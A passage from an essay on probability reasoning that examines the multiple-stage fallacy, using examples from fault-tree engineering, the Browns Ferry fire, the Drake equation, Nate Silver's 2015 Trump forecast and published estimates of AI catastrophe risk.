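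McGrew's objection is less useful to a forecaster than to a historian. A historian may have testimony that the last event in a series happened, but a forecaster has no such testimony about a future event. Evidence about a late step in a plan usually concerns what would happen if the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a treaty has a 30 percent chance of being signed, and trials have shown that inspectors could enforce it 95 percent of the time. Unless the trials also make governments more willing to sign, the chance of a signed and enforced treaty is 28.5 percent, even though the high figure for enforcement is justified. In that case, Plantinga's reply about the agnostic is right. If the trials instead persuade doubtful governments and raise the chance of a signature to 60 percent, the chance of a signed and enforced treaty doubles to 57 percent, while the figure for enforcement stays at 95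 percent.

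## Whether every listed condition is required

Suppose a five-person commission will vote on whether to close a dangerous laboratory, and each member has a 50 percent chance of voting for closure, whatever the others do. If closure requires a unanimous vote, its chance is 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent. If three votes are enough, its chance is 50 percent, because a majority for closure is as likely as a majority against.

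| Votes needed | Each vote 20% likely | Each vote 50% likely | Each vote 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Any four | 0.7% | 19% | 74% |
| Any three | 5.8% | 50% | 94% |
| Any one | 67% | 97% | 99.97% |

Someone who lists five conditions and multiplies their probabilities has assumed that all five are required. If any three would be enough and each is 50 percent likely, the result is 16 times too low. Success can still be unlikely when only three are needed. If each condition is 20 percent likely, the chance of meeting at least three is about 180 times the chance of meeting all five, but it is still only 5.8 percent.

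### One route and all the routes

Plantinga's product was a lower limit because his conclusion could be true even if some of the steps were false. Joseph Carlsmith says the product of the probabilities of his six conditions for an AI catastrophe is also a lower limit. For any other list, the meaning of the product depends on whether every step is required and whether the steps together are enough.

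| | The steps together guarantee the outcome | They do not guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is required | The product is the exact probability | The product is an upper limit |
| Some step is optional | The product is a lower limit | The product is neither |

Many real lists probably include some steps that aren't necessary and omit others that are.

When the steps do guarantee the outcome, its full probability is:

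P(outcome) = P(every step happens) + P(some step fails) × P(outcome | some step fails)

A doubter who reports only the product assumes that success is impossible if any listed condition fails. In a long chain, that assumption can affect the total far more than the product does. The critic who gave ten governments a 20 percent chance each of pausing AI arrived at one in ten million. Suppose a pause had one chance in a thousand of succeeding even if some of the ten stayed out. Its total probability would then be about one in a thousand, roughly ten thousand times the critic's figure. The critic may be right that a pause would fail without all ten, but that depends on which states a pause needs, and multiplying the ten figures doesn't show that.

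Engineers face the same problem when they estimate the chance of a breakdown. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls results of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" and says they generally mean that the analyst has missed more likely ways for the failure to happen. Some tiny probabilities are real, such as the chance of guessing the order of a shuffled deck, but a tiny figure for something that people could bring about in many ways is a good reason to look for ways that were left out.

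Sometimes the alternative routes are too unlikely to matter. jefftk defends using a single chain of steps for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He saw one main path, in which someone scans the frozen brain and runs it as a computer simulation. He put the chance of reviving the body below 0.1 percent, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. Leaving out that route hardly matters if the main chain comes to 5 percent, but if the main chain came to 0.01 percent, the omitted route could be nearly ten times as likely.

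When there are several routes, their probabilities can be added as long as no case is counted under more than one:

P(outcome) = P(route 1) + P(route 2 but not route 1) + P(route 3 but neither route 1 nor route 2) + …

NASA describes a method that divides the ways a system can fail into combinations that cannot occur together, then adds their probabilities. If the list of combinations is incomplete, the sum is only a lower limit on the probability of failure, but a better one than the probability of a single combination.

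Take an imaginary plan to stop factories from making a chemical that would in time poison the oceans.

| Step, given the steps above | Chance |
|---|---|
| Scientists discover the danger | 90% |
| The main governments accept the findings | 80% |
| Governments sign a treaty that bans the chemical | 30% |
| Enough parliaments ratify the treaty | 40% |
| Manufacturers comply | 80% |

The product is 6.9 percent. The treaty is the least likely part, with only a 12 percent chance of being both signed and ratified. But suppose that, if the treaty fails, the few countries with factories have a 25 percent chance of banning the chemical under their own laws, and that manufacturers would be as likely to comply as under the treaty. This second route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.88 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 12.7 percent. The 0.88 is the chance that the treaty fails, so the two routes don't overlap and their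 probabilities can be added. The total is 19.6 percent, nearly three times the original answer, even though all five figures behind that answer were correct.

Both routes require the other three steps. If manufacturers are never more than 80 percent likely to comply, the plan's chance cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 57.6 percent, no matter how many substitutes for the treaty exist. The plan's chance lies between the product of all the listed probabilities and the product of those for the required steps alone.

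### Telling required steps from optional ones

Fault tree analysis, the method in NASA's handbook, works backwards from the disaster. The analyst finds every realistic combination of failures that would cause it, then inverts the result to get "minimal prevention sets". Preventing every failure in any one of these sets guarantees that the disaster does not happen, and no set includes a failure that could be left out.

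One of NASA's examples is a pair of pumps that draw water from a single tank. If either pump can supply enough water, there are two prevention sets: keep the tank and pump 1 working, or keep the tank and pump 2 working. Only the tank is in both sets, so only the tank is required. If the tank and the pumps each work 90 percent of the time, independently, all three work 72.9 percent of the time, but the system supplies enough water 89.1 percent of the time.

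A forecaster can treat a political plan the same way, by listing each set of steps that would be enough for it to succeed and counting a step as required only if it appears in every set. The result is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of the possible ways to succeed. NASA acknowledges a similar limit in fault trees, which cover only the faults the analyst considers realistic.

A step is probably optional if it describes a means rather than the end. The treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions is an example. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 35 of the 44. The other nine include the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. In 1996, when the treaty was new, a chain argument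 would have predicted this shortfall well. Even if each state had a 90 percent chance of ratifying once those before it had, the chance of all 44 doing so would have been about 1 percent.

But the ratifications are a means of stopping nuclear tests, and most testing has stopped even though the treaty is not in force. In The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the UN official Izumi Nakamitsu warns that new tests would "erode decades of restraint". There have been exceptions. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996, and President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which they deny. The 1 percent was a fair estimate of the chance that the treaty would enter into force, but it was not an estimate of the chance that most tests would end.

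Another sign that a step isn't required is that a different step on the list could do the same job. A plan might include both a heavy tax on a dangerous product and a ban on it, though an effective ban makes the tax unnecessary. Often one step can only partly replace another, as with Nate Soares's conditions for surviving advanced AI, which he says trade off against each other. A treaty between rivals needs strict inspections, for example, while allies may manage with looser ones. Requiring both strict inspections and close trust sets a higher standard than the outcome needs.

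The most direct evidence that a step is optional is a case where someone succeeded without it. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. The last was an "Endgame" at the party's convention. As Yudkowsky points out, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight. Earlier candidates had often won this way too. A forecaster could have dropped the sixth stage, or given it a probability close to 100 percent for a candidate who already had a majority of delegates, and reached nearly the same answer.

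A step is required when physics, law or logic rules out the outcome without it. No pump can deliver water from an empty tank. The law requires all 44 ratifications only for the treaty to take effect, and governments can sometimes change such a rule or work around it. Whether a step is logically required depends on how the forecaster words the outcome, so every member's vote is required if the forecast is for a unanimous vote but not if it is for a majority.

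Many conditions in political forecasts are weaker than any of these. "The government will not act unless the public demands it" describes what usually happens. Suppose public demand has a 30 percent chance of arising, and the government acts 60 percent of the time with it and 10 percent of the time without it. The chance of action is then 25 percent, but a forecaster who treats public demand as necessary gets 18 percent. The gap grows if the list has several such conditions, because treating each one as necessary leaves out some cases in which the plan would have worked.

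### Overrating a list of routes

Someone who looks for alternative routes can make the opposite mistake, the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, by calling an outcome disjunctive, listing many routes to it, and giving each too high a probability. Suppose there are ten routes, and each has a 2 percent chance of working if those before it have failed. The chance that at least one works is 18 percent. A forecaster who gives each route 10 percent, which seems modest, gets 65 percent.

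People seldom do this calculation openly. More often, they say there are many ways to avert a disaster, or many ways for it to happen, and leave the listener to imagine a high total. Without seeing the separate probabilities, nobody can object to them. In the marble experiments, people underestimated the chance of at least one success when they judged it as a whole, but rating the routes one at a time can make the estimate too high. Having many routes doesn't make the total wrong if the separate probabilities are right and the forecaster combines them correctly.

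A chain argument can contain the same mistake, because a plan that needs every step can fail at any of them. In the first version of his cryonics model, jefftk had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He says he had corrected this by a later version.

Adding the probabilities of overlapping routes raises the total further. In the five-member commission, any three members who vote for closure are enough, and there are ten possible groups of three. Each group has a 12.5 percent chance that all its members vote for closure, so the ten probabilities add up to 125 percent. The true probability of a majority is 50 percent. If exactly four members vote for closure, they contain four different groups of three, so the addition counts that result four times. It counts a unanimous vote ten times. Of the 32 equally likely ways the members can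 vote, 16 produce a majority for closure, but the repeated counting raises that number to 40.

For two routes, the correction is to subtract the cases in which both work:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The formula also helps identify inconsistent estimates. In an example from jefftk, someone gives a 50 percent chance that their country will go to war, a 50 percent chance of war with Russia, and a 50 percent chance of war with China. These figures are consistent only if the country would never fight one war without the other. If the two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be 75 percent.

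When the probabilities are small, the overlap is small too. If two independent routes each have a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1.99 percent, so adding them to get 2 percent is almost exact. NASA accepts simple addition for small probabilities but advises a more accurate method when the sum is above 10 percent. Addition never gives too low a total. Any error therefore makes an engineer's estimate of the chance of a breakdown more cautious, but makes an estimate of the chance that people will avert a catastrophe too optimistic.

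A long list of routes can also make success look more likely than it is if every route needs the same step. For example, if ten draft treaties all need the same two governments to sign, the chance that any of them succeeds is no higher than the chance that both governments are willing to sign one.

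## What happens when the conditions share a cause

All ten draft treaties depend on the willingness of the two governments. That willingness is a common cause, a single factor that makes several conditions succeed or fail together. When the conditions are required steps, not alternative routes, a common cause makes the probability that they all succeed higher than the product of their separate probabilities, because the steps tend to succeed together.

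The limits of 0 and 90 percent for ten steps at 90 percent each come from a general formula, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935 and which was already implicit in George Boole's work of the 1850s. For n conditions:

max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all of them) ≤ the smallest of P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ)

Six conditions that are each 50 percent likely can therefore all hold with any probability from 0 to 50 percent. The chance is 50 percent if one coin toss settles all six, and zero if the second condition holds only when the first fails. If the conditions are independent, the chance is 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent, so multiplying can overstate the true chance by at most 1.6 percentage points but understate it by up to 48. For ten governments that are each 20 percent likely to pause AI development, the chance that all ten pause can be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent, and the critic's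 figure of one in ten million is practically at the bottom of that range.

A wrong assumption of independence contributed to a murder case in England. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died suddenly, one in 1996 and the other in 1998. About one baby in 8,500 in families like hers died without explanation, and a pediatrician multiplied that figure by itself to tell the court that two such deaths had a probability of about 1 in 73 million. But there is evidence that these deaths run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or a shared environment. The 1 in 8,500 rate alone is consistent with any probability of two deaths from zero to 1 in 8,500. For example, if a family that has lost one baby is ten times as likely to lose the next, the probability of two deaths is about 1 in 7.2 million. The court convicted Clark in 1999,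 and she spent three years in prison before an appeal succeeded.

### Competent and incompetent institutions

Suppose preventing a catastrophe takes six steps, and there is a 30 percent chance that the responsible institutions are competent. If they are, each step succeeds 90 percent of the time. If they aren't, each succeeds 20 percent of the time. The steps are otherwise independent.

The average chance for any one step is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41 percent. Someone who multiplies six of these averages gets 0.5 percent. The correct calculation multiplies within each case and averages afterwards:

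0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.2⁶ = 15.9%

The true chance is about 34 times the product of the averages. Almost all of that chance comes from the case where the institutions are competent.

The chain rule gives the same answer, as it must, provided the forecaster raises the figure for each step to reflect the earlier successes.

| Step | Chance of success, given the earlier successes | Chance that institutions are competent, once this step has succeeded |
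|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 66% |
| 2 | 66% | 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 99% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The right probability for the sixth step is more than twice that for the first, although the sixth step is no easier. A forecaster who goes down the list one item at a time could easily miss this. It is simpler to ask about the institutions directly and multiply separately for each possible answer.

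The result then depends mostly on the chance that the institutions are competent. The plan succeeds 5.3 percent of the time if that chance is 10 percent instead of 30, and 0.5 percent of the time if it is 1 percent. Raising the success rate of incompetent institutions from 20 to 30 percent per step hardly changes the result.

### One unknown success rate

Competence may be a matter of degree. Suppose ten steps all have the same success rate, but nobody knows what it is, and every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. Each step considered separately has a 50 percent chance, and ten halves multiplied together give 1 in 1,024. The chance that all ten succeed is really the average of p¹⁰ over every possible rate p:

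∫₀¹ p¹⁰ dp = 1/11

That is 9.1 percent, about 93 times as much. Laplace's rule, which gave 90.1 percent for the red widgets, produces the same result. The first step succeeds with probability 1/2, the second with probability 2/3 if the first did, the third with probability 3/4 if the first two did, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. The product of these probabilities is 1/11.

The chance of ten failures is also 1 in 11. If one success out of ten were enough, the chance of success would be 99.9 percent under independence, but only 90.9 percent with the shared unknown rate. So anyone who argues that a common cause makes it more likely that every step on a long list of required steps will succeed should also accept that it makes it less likely that at least one of a long list of alternatives will.

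Complete ignorance is an extreme case. If the forecaster knows that the success rate is between 40 and 60 percent, the probability of ten successes is 0.16 percent, not much more than the 0.1 percent you get by multiplying ten halves. A common cause makes a large difference only when it could make success much more or much less likely than average.

### A floor under the chance of survival

Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), uses this kind of reasoning in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He puts the chance that misaligned AI causes ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent, because many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive. He expected readers to object that he was multiplying correlated probabilities, and he agrees that they are correlated, since being able to solve one of the problems is evidence of being able to solve the others. He concludes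 that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

This floor is slightly too high as he states it, because competent people can also fail. In the example with two kinds of institutions, the chance that the institutions are competent is 30 percent, but a plan with twenty steps succeeds only 3.6 percent of the time. That is still far higher than the 1 in 55 million that comes from raising the average chance of success to the twentieth power. Soares also mentions a second floor, the chance that humanity avoids the problem of aligning AI altogether, for example by first creating detailed computer simulations of human brains.

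Soares thinks the chance that he is wrong about competence is small, mainly because of the American response to COVID-19. By his account, the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment. He doubts that a frightening AI accident would make governments act sensibly, as some people hope, because the pandemic was a warning of that kind and a shock can leave the world in an even stranger state than before. After the 2012 presidential election, he expected pressure among American voters to produce more sensible parties, but the 2016 election disappointed him. He also suspects that people overrate the fields they know least. Technical researchers can see that their own work is in a bad state but imagine that policy experts have things under control, and policy experts make the same mistake about technical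 researchers.

That is reasonable evidence for pessimism, but it is a small sample. The same federal government helped pay for vaccines that its regulators authorised within a year of the virus's discovery. Soares says his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. If competence varies that much between subjects, a badly handled pandemic is weaker evidence about how well we would handle AI, but the steps of a plan for AI could still share a cause.

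Soares's conclusion can still be reasonable if the steps are correlated. With six steps and the success rates used above, the chance of survival is below 10 percent whenever the chance of competence is below about 19 percent. Someone who disagrees with him has to argue about competence, because adding or removing steps would do little to settle the disagreement.

### Backup systems that fail together

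The same mathematics applies to reactor safety, with success and failure exchanged. A reactor has several emergency cooling systems, any one of which may be enough, so the danger is that they all fail. If the failures were independent, a few backups would make that almost impossible. But a single event can make several components fail, which is called a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 assessment of accident risk at American nuclear plants.

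A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed why shared causes matter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bulletin *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) reports that workers had opened a seal around some cables to add more. On 22 March, a worker used a lit candle to check the temporary replacement for air leaks, and the polyurethane caught fire. The fire burned thousands of cables over about seven and a half hours. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), it disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems for one reactor and many of those for a second. The plant had two separate sets of safety equipment so that one could replace the other, but circuits in both were failing, according to Nuclear Engineering International. As Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, "a common cause can defeat multiple barriers".

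The water above the first reactor's core fell from 201 inches to 43, and What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire* estimates that the core would have been uncovered in about another hour. The operators lowered the pressure in the reactor so that a condensate booster pump, which was not meant for emergencies, could supply enough water. An analyst who had listed only the emergency systems would have greatly underestimated the chance that they would all fail, and would have overlooked the pump that prevented the damage.

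Engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how much shared causes add to the risk. They assume that a fraction of each component's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable every similar component at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. Suppose each pump has a 1 percent chance of failing when needed, and beta is 10 percent. Then the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 percent, and each pump has a 0.9 percent chance of failing independently.

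| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if beta is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The second pump helps a lot, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. Adding pumps can never make total failure less likely than 1 in 1,000, just as adding problems can never push Soares's estimate below his floor. Reducing beta to 1 percent, perhaps by running the cables through separate rooms, would lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

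The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables everything, but the fire at Browns Ferry left some of the second reactor's emergency systems working. Engineers have more elaborate models for partial failures. They look for possible shared causes in what components have in common, such as design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. A forecaster can do the same with the steps of a political plan. If three steps depend on the same legislature, or on the public believing the same scientific finding, their probabilities should rise and fall together.

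### Causes that help one step and hurt another

A common cause can also make the product too high. Suppose a plan needs governments to act quickly and to cooperate, and there is a 50 percent chance of a frightening accident beforehand. After an accident, governments act quickly 90 percent of the time, but they blame one another and cooperate only 20 percent of the time. Without an accident, they act quickly 10 percent of the time and cooperate 80 percent of the time. Each step has a 50 percent chance overall, so multiplying the two gives 25 percent. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 13 percent.

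Success at one step can make success at another less likely. Kyburg's lottery is the extreme case, since each of a thousand tickets will probably lose but they can't all lose. An AI pause would be a milder case if each government that joined made it more tempting for the next to stay out. Correlation between the steps is therefore not in itself a reason to raise the estimated chance that they all succeed. The forecaster has to say what the steps have in common and whether it makes them tend to succeed or fail together.

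When the product of the probabilities is already tiny, a negative correlation makes little practical difference. It might reduce a chance of one in a million to zero, while a positive correlation could raise the same chance to several percent. This difference in the size of the possible error doesn't show that positive correlations are more common.

### When uncertainty about the probabilities matters

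Most forecasters are unsure of the figures they multiply, and this uncertainty affects the answers to some questions but not others, as a dispute about extraterrestrial life shows. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilization remains detectable. Many people who fill in their best guesses get a large number and then wonder why nobody has found any aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

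Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from treating the guesses as certain. In their simplified model, the chance that a civilization arises around any one star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations on average, and the probability that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2, the probability of an empty galaxy is 21.45 percent.

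The average number of civilizations is still 100 in the second version, but that average combines cases with up to 51,200 civilizations and cases in which they are so rare that the galaxy probably has none. The nine factors vary independently of each other, but all 100 billion stars share the same nine values. Those values are a common cause, so the stars tend to fail together to produce civilizations, as the cooling systems at Browns Ferry failed together.

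When Sandberg and colleagues use more realistic ranges for the Drake equation itself, they get an average of 27 million civilizations but a median of 0.32, and a 52 percent chance that the expected number is below one. The most uncertain factor is how often life begins. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of an expected number below one is still 41 percent. They treat the factors as uncorrelated, but checked two possible links, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found that each had a modest effect.

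In the simplified model, the chance that one particular star has a civilization is one in a billion whether each factor is exactly 0.1 or is uncertain but averages 0.1, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Uncertainty matters when the question covers many trials that share the same unknown values, or when several steps of one plan depend on the same unknown, as in the example of the ten steps that share a single success rate.

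In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied the method to the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's model. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent. Bates's best estimate of the risk was 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of odds, which gives very small values much more weight than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of the same results was about 9.6 percent.

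Several readers objected that a catastrophe is a single event, so the ordinary average is the right one. If a fair coin decides whether the risk is 3 percent or 33 percent, the overall risk is 18 percent. One reader pointed out that Bates's own results included a 7.6 percent chance that the risk is above 35 percent. That part alone contributes at least 2.7 percent, so the total cannot be 1.6 percent. The objection is correct if that figure is meant to be the probability of a catastrophe.

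Bates also had a more practical reason for looking at the whole range. He compared the problem to buying a house that may have faulty wiring. If one electrician did the wiring, the house has a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year, and if another did it, the chance is 1 percent. The owner should find out which electrician it was, because only the dangerous wiring needs replacing. An average risk obscures this difference, but it is still the right probability of a fire until the owner finds out.

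Another objection was that mixing different people's answers ignores the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10 percent chance and another gives each 99 percent. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If a simulation mixes their answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6 percent, because most combinations include some of the 10 percent answers. Bates replied that the correlations in his survey were fairly weak. But when he kept each person's answers together, the ordinary average rose from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent, though missing answers may explain part of the difference.

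Which figure is better depends on why some people gave high probabilities throughout. If they had evidence about something that affects several steps, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, mixing their answers with other people's removes a real connection between the steps. But if they were just more pessimistic by temperament, their answers aren't evidence that the steps are connected.

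## Why people set the odds of later steps too low

When the steps of a plan share a cause, each success should raise the estimated odds of the later steps. Yudkowsky thinks people raise them far too little, and his main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. The six stages were an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the convention. By Yudkowsky's account, Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, and six halves multiplied together make about 1.6 percent.

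If those figures were right, Trump's chance should have doubled with every stage he passed. By late March 2016 he had passed four, which left two stages at 50 percent each, or a 25 percent chance of passing both. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 75 percent.

| Date | Stages passed | Chance if each remaining stage is 50% likely | Estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
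| August 2015 | None | 1.6% | 2% (Silver) |
| Early January 2016 | Two at most | 6.3% at most | 12 or 13% (Silver) |
| Late March 2016 | Four | 25% | 75% (prediction markets) |

The January estimate, from Morris (2016) in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, was already higher than Silver's original figures implied. It works out to a chance of about 59 percent at each of the four remaining stages, while the market price in March works out to 87 percent at each of the last two. Yet in December, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver had added a note to his article saying that the most difficult hurdles were still ahead.

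### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

The multiple-stage fallacy, as Yudkowsky describes it, covers several mistakes that can each make the product too small. He thinks Silver was probably imagining the Trump of summer 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring. Silver should have imagined a Trump who had survived months of scrutiny, done well in the early states and outlasted most of his rivals. Those successes would have been evidence about both Trump and Republican voters, and a reason to expect him to do well in later contests too.

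Silver knew that later probabilities should assume earlier success. Yudkowsky's explanation is that an imagined success changes people's minds much less than a real one. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) found something like this in an experiment on how people revise their beliefs. Participants who had to think through hypothetical information departed from the correct calculation, partly because they treated hypothetical signals as less informative. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) shows mathematically that, in the extreme case, a person who can draw no inferences from hypothetical facts will show correlation neglect, treating related events as if they were unrelated. Such a forecaster would give the sixth stage the same 50 percent as the first. Together the two papers support the direction of the error, but neither deals with long political forecasts, so they provide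 little evidence about its size.

People also tend to choose numbers near the middle. To agree with the market in March, a forecaster had to give Trump about an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and about a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. Yudkowsky points out that these odds might have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them, especially to readers who have learned that events people call 90 percent likely usually happen less often than that. That finding is about such estimates in general, but some steps follow almost automatically once the earlier ones have happened, and for those even 90 percent is too low.

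When a forecaster gives each stage a middling probability, the final estimate depends on how many stages the forecaster lists. Suppose the delegate stage is 80 percent likely, and someone splits it into four months of primaries. The four monthly figures must still multiply to 80 percent, so each must be about 95 percent. A cautious forecaster who writes 80 percent for each month gets 41 percent for the whole stage, without having learned anything new about the race. As Yudkowsky notes, a skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

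Yudkowsky also complained that people overlook other ways to reach the outcome, but did not think this played a critical role in Silver's forecast.

### Why Trump's win does not refute the 2 percent

Yudkowsky allows that the original 2 percent may have been reasonable. If it was, and the market's 75 percent in March was also right, then Trump's chance of passing the first four stages was 2 ÷ 75, or 2.7 percent, which is about 40 percent per stage. In that case, Silver set the odds too high for the early stages and too low for the late ones, and the two errors cancelled. If 50 percent was right for each of the first four stages, the overall chance was 0.5⁴ × 0.75, or 4.7 percent, so the mistake about the late stages lowered the August forecast from about 5 percent to about 2.

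Even the gap between 25 and 75 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. In August, the right figure for the last two stages was an average over all the ways Trump might pass the first four, including those in which he barely passed and was short of delegates. The market price in March applied only to the way he actually passed them.

The nomination alone is weak evidence that the 2 percent forecast was too low, because events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. If a forecaster correctly gives each of fifty unrelated events a 2 percent chance, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will happen.

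In May 2016 Silver suggested that his starting estimate of Trump's chances should have been 10 to 12 percent. A reader of the neuroscientist Sam Wang's election blog explained that six or eight comparable candidates had all lost, and that Silver was now allowing for the small number of cases. Laplace's rule gives the next such candidate a 1/8 chance of winning after six losses, or 1/10 after eight. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) objected that such figures depend on taste, and that Silver would probably not have revised his if Trump had lost.

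If the choice is between 2 and 12 percent, Trump's win favors the higher figure, but only by a factor of six. Someone who thought beforehand that 2 percent was nine times as likely to be right should still prefer it afterwards, at odds of 9 to 6.

The bad forecast also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve multiplication. Silver had relied on political scientists' evidence that party elites tend to get the nominee they want, and on a few earlier campaigns in which insurgents had faded. In his 2026 article *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver calls his dismissal of Trump "the biggest mistake of my career" and blames it on treating a pattern from a small sample as a law, when the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Wang (2016), in *Did data journalism lose*, was harsher, arguing that it was possible to recognize Trump as a serious contender by January and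 that people at Silver's site had been slow to accept evidence they disliked. Either mistake would have lowered a single direct estimate as easily as six separate ones.

### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky called this way of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and concluded that people should stop using it altogether. His other example was an article on cryonics by Jeff Kaufman, which he described as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

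Kaufman replied in March 2016 that he had used conditional probabilities from the start. For instance, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics organization would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to imagine what the world would be like by the time a late step came up. If people ever got as far as simulating a frozen brain, they would very likely have cheap and powerful computers, so he thought the simulation was fairly unlikely to be too expensive. He had not been looking for a low answer, either. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

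Kaufman agrees that it is very hard to imagine several successes and grasp what they would mean, and that forecasts made this way therefore deserve less trust. He still thinks the steps are worth writing down, because people have few other ways to estimate something large and uncertain, and thinking through the steps helps them avoid overly optimistic plans. He also argues that two examples cannot show whether a method usually fails. Businesses routinely use this one to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and he thinks it works much better there than a single guess.

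The comparison with businesses makes forecasting look easier than it is, though. If 1,000 people visit a shop's website, 100 put something in the basket and 40 of those pay, the conditional probabilities are 10 and 40 percent. The shop gets the second figure by counting only people who had already filled a basket, so nobody has to imagine that the earlier step has succeeded. A forecaster can't do the same for a worldwide treaty, because governments haven't made a thousand attempts at one.

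The chain rule is a theorem, so abandoning it is not really an option. Someone who gives Trump a 2 percent chance overall and a 50 percent chance at each of the first four stages has implicitly given him a 32 percent chance of getting through the last two. It is more useful to work out such implied figures and ask whether they are believable.

### A run of successes as evidence for whoever predicted it

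A forecaster who imagines the early steps succeeding may not know why they succeeded, but the successes are still informative if someone else expected them. A trader who bets against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time, should hesitate to bet against Boeing on Thursday. The people on the other side keep being right, which is a reason to defer to them even if the three bets had nothing in common and the trader still can't see what was wrong with any of them.

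Suppose a doubter gives each of ten steps a 50 percent chance of success, an optimist gives each 90 percent, and the doubter admits a 10 percent chance that the optimist is right. The doubter should then give the first step a 54 percent chance. Five successes in a row are about 19 times as probable on the optimist's figures as on the doubter's. After seeing them, the doubter should think it 68 percent likely that the optimist is right, and give the sixth step a 77 percent chance. Before any of the steps happen, the doubter should therefore put the chance that all ten succeed at 3.6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for someone who gives every step 54 percent.

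Giving a whole series of predictions even a small chance of coming true therefore limits how many of its steps can be unlikely. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent can set at most three of the conditional probabilities at 50 percent or lower, however long the series is, because four probabilities of 50 percent multiply to only 6.25 percent.

The argument requires someone who made the predictions in advance, and among many optimists a few will be right several times in a row by luck. The kind of success also matters. A team that has fixed three faults, each after it appeared, has shown that it can repair faults, but it has also failed three times to catch one beforehand, which counts against it if the fourth fault would be fatal.

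The evidence that forecasters neglect this kind of learning is weak. Among the people who reviewed Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI risk, those who gave one stage a higher probability tended to give the other stages higher probabilities too, as would happen if each reviewer's general outlook affected every answer. But the sample is very small and the correlations are not independent, so a simple significance test overstates the evidence for this pattern. Even a well-established correlation would not show that any reviewer had learned too little from the imagined successes.

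### Splitting an event into parts

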